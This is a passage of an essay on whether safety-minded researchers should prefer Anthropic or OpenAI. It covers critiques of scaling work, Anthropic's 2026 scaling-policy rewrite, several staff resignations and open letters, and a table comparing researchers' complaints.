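The oldest objection to Anthropic is that it accelerated the AI race it hoped to make safer. Critics in the effective altruism movement point first to its founders' work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. In 2020 several future founders published the "scaling laws", which describe how a model's performance improves with more data, compute and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). In the critics' view, this work showed everyone else what to build. The founders then started another competitor, which sold its models to large companies and the military.

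At the time, Amodei's circle argued that somebody would soon scale up language models anyway, and that it was better for careful people to do it first. Critics reply that Google had invented the underlying design but did not invest heavily until ChatGPT appeared. One critic guesses that OpenAI brought forward a product like ChatGPT by at least a few years, largely because of the people who later founded Anthropic.

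Google's slowness suggests that the race could have started later, but it doesn't show how much later, so "a few years" is a guess. The argument is a poor reason to choose OpenAI over Anthropic, because much of the criticized work took place at OpenAI, which continued it. It is a better reason to avoid both. Even then, someone deciding in 2026 can't undo GPT-3. They have to ask whether their own job would speed up the next model, and that depends more on the role than on the company's history.

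### Changes to Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy, which 80,000 Hours had praised, set out what safeguards the company should have as its models became more capable. In early 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped a promise to hold back more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that stopping on its own, while less careful competitors continued, would not make anyone safer.

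That is a serious argument, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. People who had joined because Anthropic would stop if necessary now had to rely on its leaders' judgement when the time came. OpenAI's critics had learned much the same lesson from the 20% pledge. An important difference was that Anthropic changed its policy openly, while OpenAI insisted it was still keeping its promise.

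Anthropic maintained in August that its commitment to scaling safely had not changed, Axios reported. OpenAI was rewriting its own framework at the same time, so a new recruit could not count on either company's written policy to last several years.

### Resignations from Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team since its formation in 2025, left in early 2026 with a letter warning that the world was "in peril". Sharma had developed defences against the use of AI in bioterrorism and written one of the first AI safety cases. Landymore wrote in *Doom and Gloom* that the letter only hinted at tensions inside Anthropic and was "painfully devoid of specifics". Sharma later wrote in *Why I Left Anthropic* that the letter was meant only as a goodbye and that the attention it received was unexpected. Losing a team leader mattered to Anthropic, but candidates could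 learn very little from the letter about what was wrong there.

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September was a much more direct attack. Coxon accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, and Fortune's *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) took its title from that charge. Four months at Anthropic gave Coxon little time to learn how the company makes decisions, but the main claim was about the danger of the technology, which people can judge without having worked there long.

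Fortune reported the same week that employees of both companies were asking former colleagues to consider whether they wanted to keep building something that could cause a catastrophe. Shaya Zarkesh made such an appeal in a letter to former colleagues at Anthropic. A letter like this may persuade people an outside critic couldn't, because its readers know the writer and can't easily dismiss them as ignorant of the work.

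The best reply to Coxon and Zarkesh is that the technology will arrive whether or not careful people help build it, and that if careful people stay away, others will make the decisions. Carlsmith had joined Anthropic despite similar worries because he thought he could help there. The reply is weaker if many people resign together, since a company that lost much of its technical staff would slow down, but one person deciding alone can't count on others resigning too.

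In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter backing Anthropic against pressure from the US Department of War, which wanted fewer limits on military use of Claude. They wrote that the government was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in" (quoted by Reece, 2026). Employees rarely defend a competitor in public, but these employees were supporting Anthropic's position in one dispute and did not say that they would rather work there.

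### Which company researchers preferred

Different complaints about the two companies would lead a dissatisfied researcher to different choices about where to work. The last column below is a judgement of how far each complaint would also count against the other company.

| Person | Left | Complaint | Does it apply to the rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI, dismissed | It punished him for contact with METR that was part of his job | Not on present evidence |
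| Wang | OpenAI, dismissed | It dismissed her over access that it had given her | Not on present evidence |
| Balesni | OpenAI, dismissed | It put corporate interests ahead of safety | Possibly |
| Robinson | OpenAI, resigned | Its culture leaves too little room for care | Largely, since he criticised AI companies in general |
| Sharma | Anthropic, resigned | Nothing specific | Unclear |
| Coxon | Anthropic, resigned | AI companies are gambling with people's lives | Yes |

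Korbak and Wang's account gives researchers who believe it a reason to avoid OpenAI, but they could still work happily at Anthropic. Agreeing with Coxon doesn't give anyone a reason to move to OpenAI. Bad news about OpenAI can therefore help Anthropic recruit, while the most damaging criticism of Anthropic tends to drive people out of frontier labs altogether.

For that reason, most alignment researchers willing to work at a frontier lab probably still ranked Anthropic first in December 2026, and the October dismissals probably widened its lead over OpenAI. The dismissals hurt OpenAI most in the monitoring of its newest models, where its recruiting had been strongest. The August pause may have won back some researchers who cared most about whether a company would ever slow down.

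This conclusion depends on indirect evidence. Zeki's hiring counts, which favoured Anthropic, ended in August and covered researchers and engineers of every kind. Nobody seems to have published a survey of alignment researchers' preferences since the dismissals, and two months is too short for a change in applications to show up in staff lists. The six people who publicly left can't represent the hundreds who stayed, took a job quietly or never applied.

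The number of researchers who now preferred neither company is even harder to estimate. The public appeals to leave suggest that the view had spread among people with inside experience. In 2023, most of those making the argument were outsiders. But the view doesn't always determine where someone works, as Carlsmith's choice shows.

The events of October made nonprofits and government institutes, the obvious alternative, both more and less attractive. A researcher at METR can criticise OpenAI without risking a job there. But METR could investigate the Hugging Face break-in only because OpenAI invited it in and gave it someone to talk to. If staff at the labs become wary of those conversations, researchers who choose to work outside will learn less about the labs, though they will be freer to publish what they learn.
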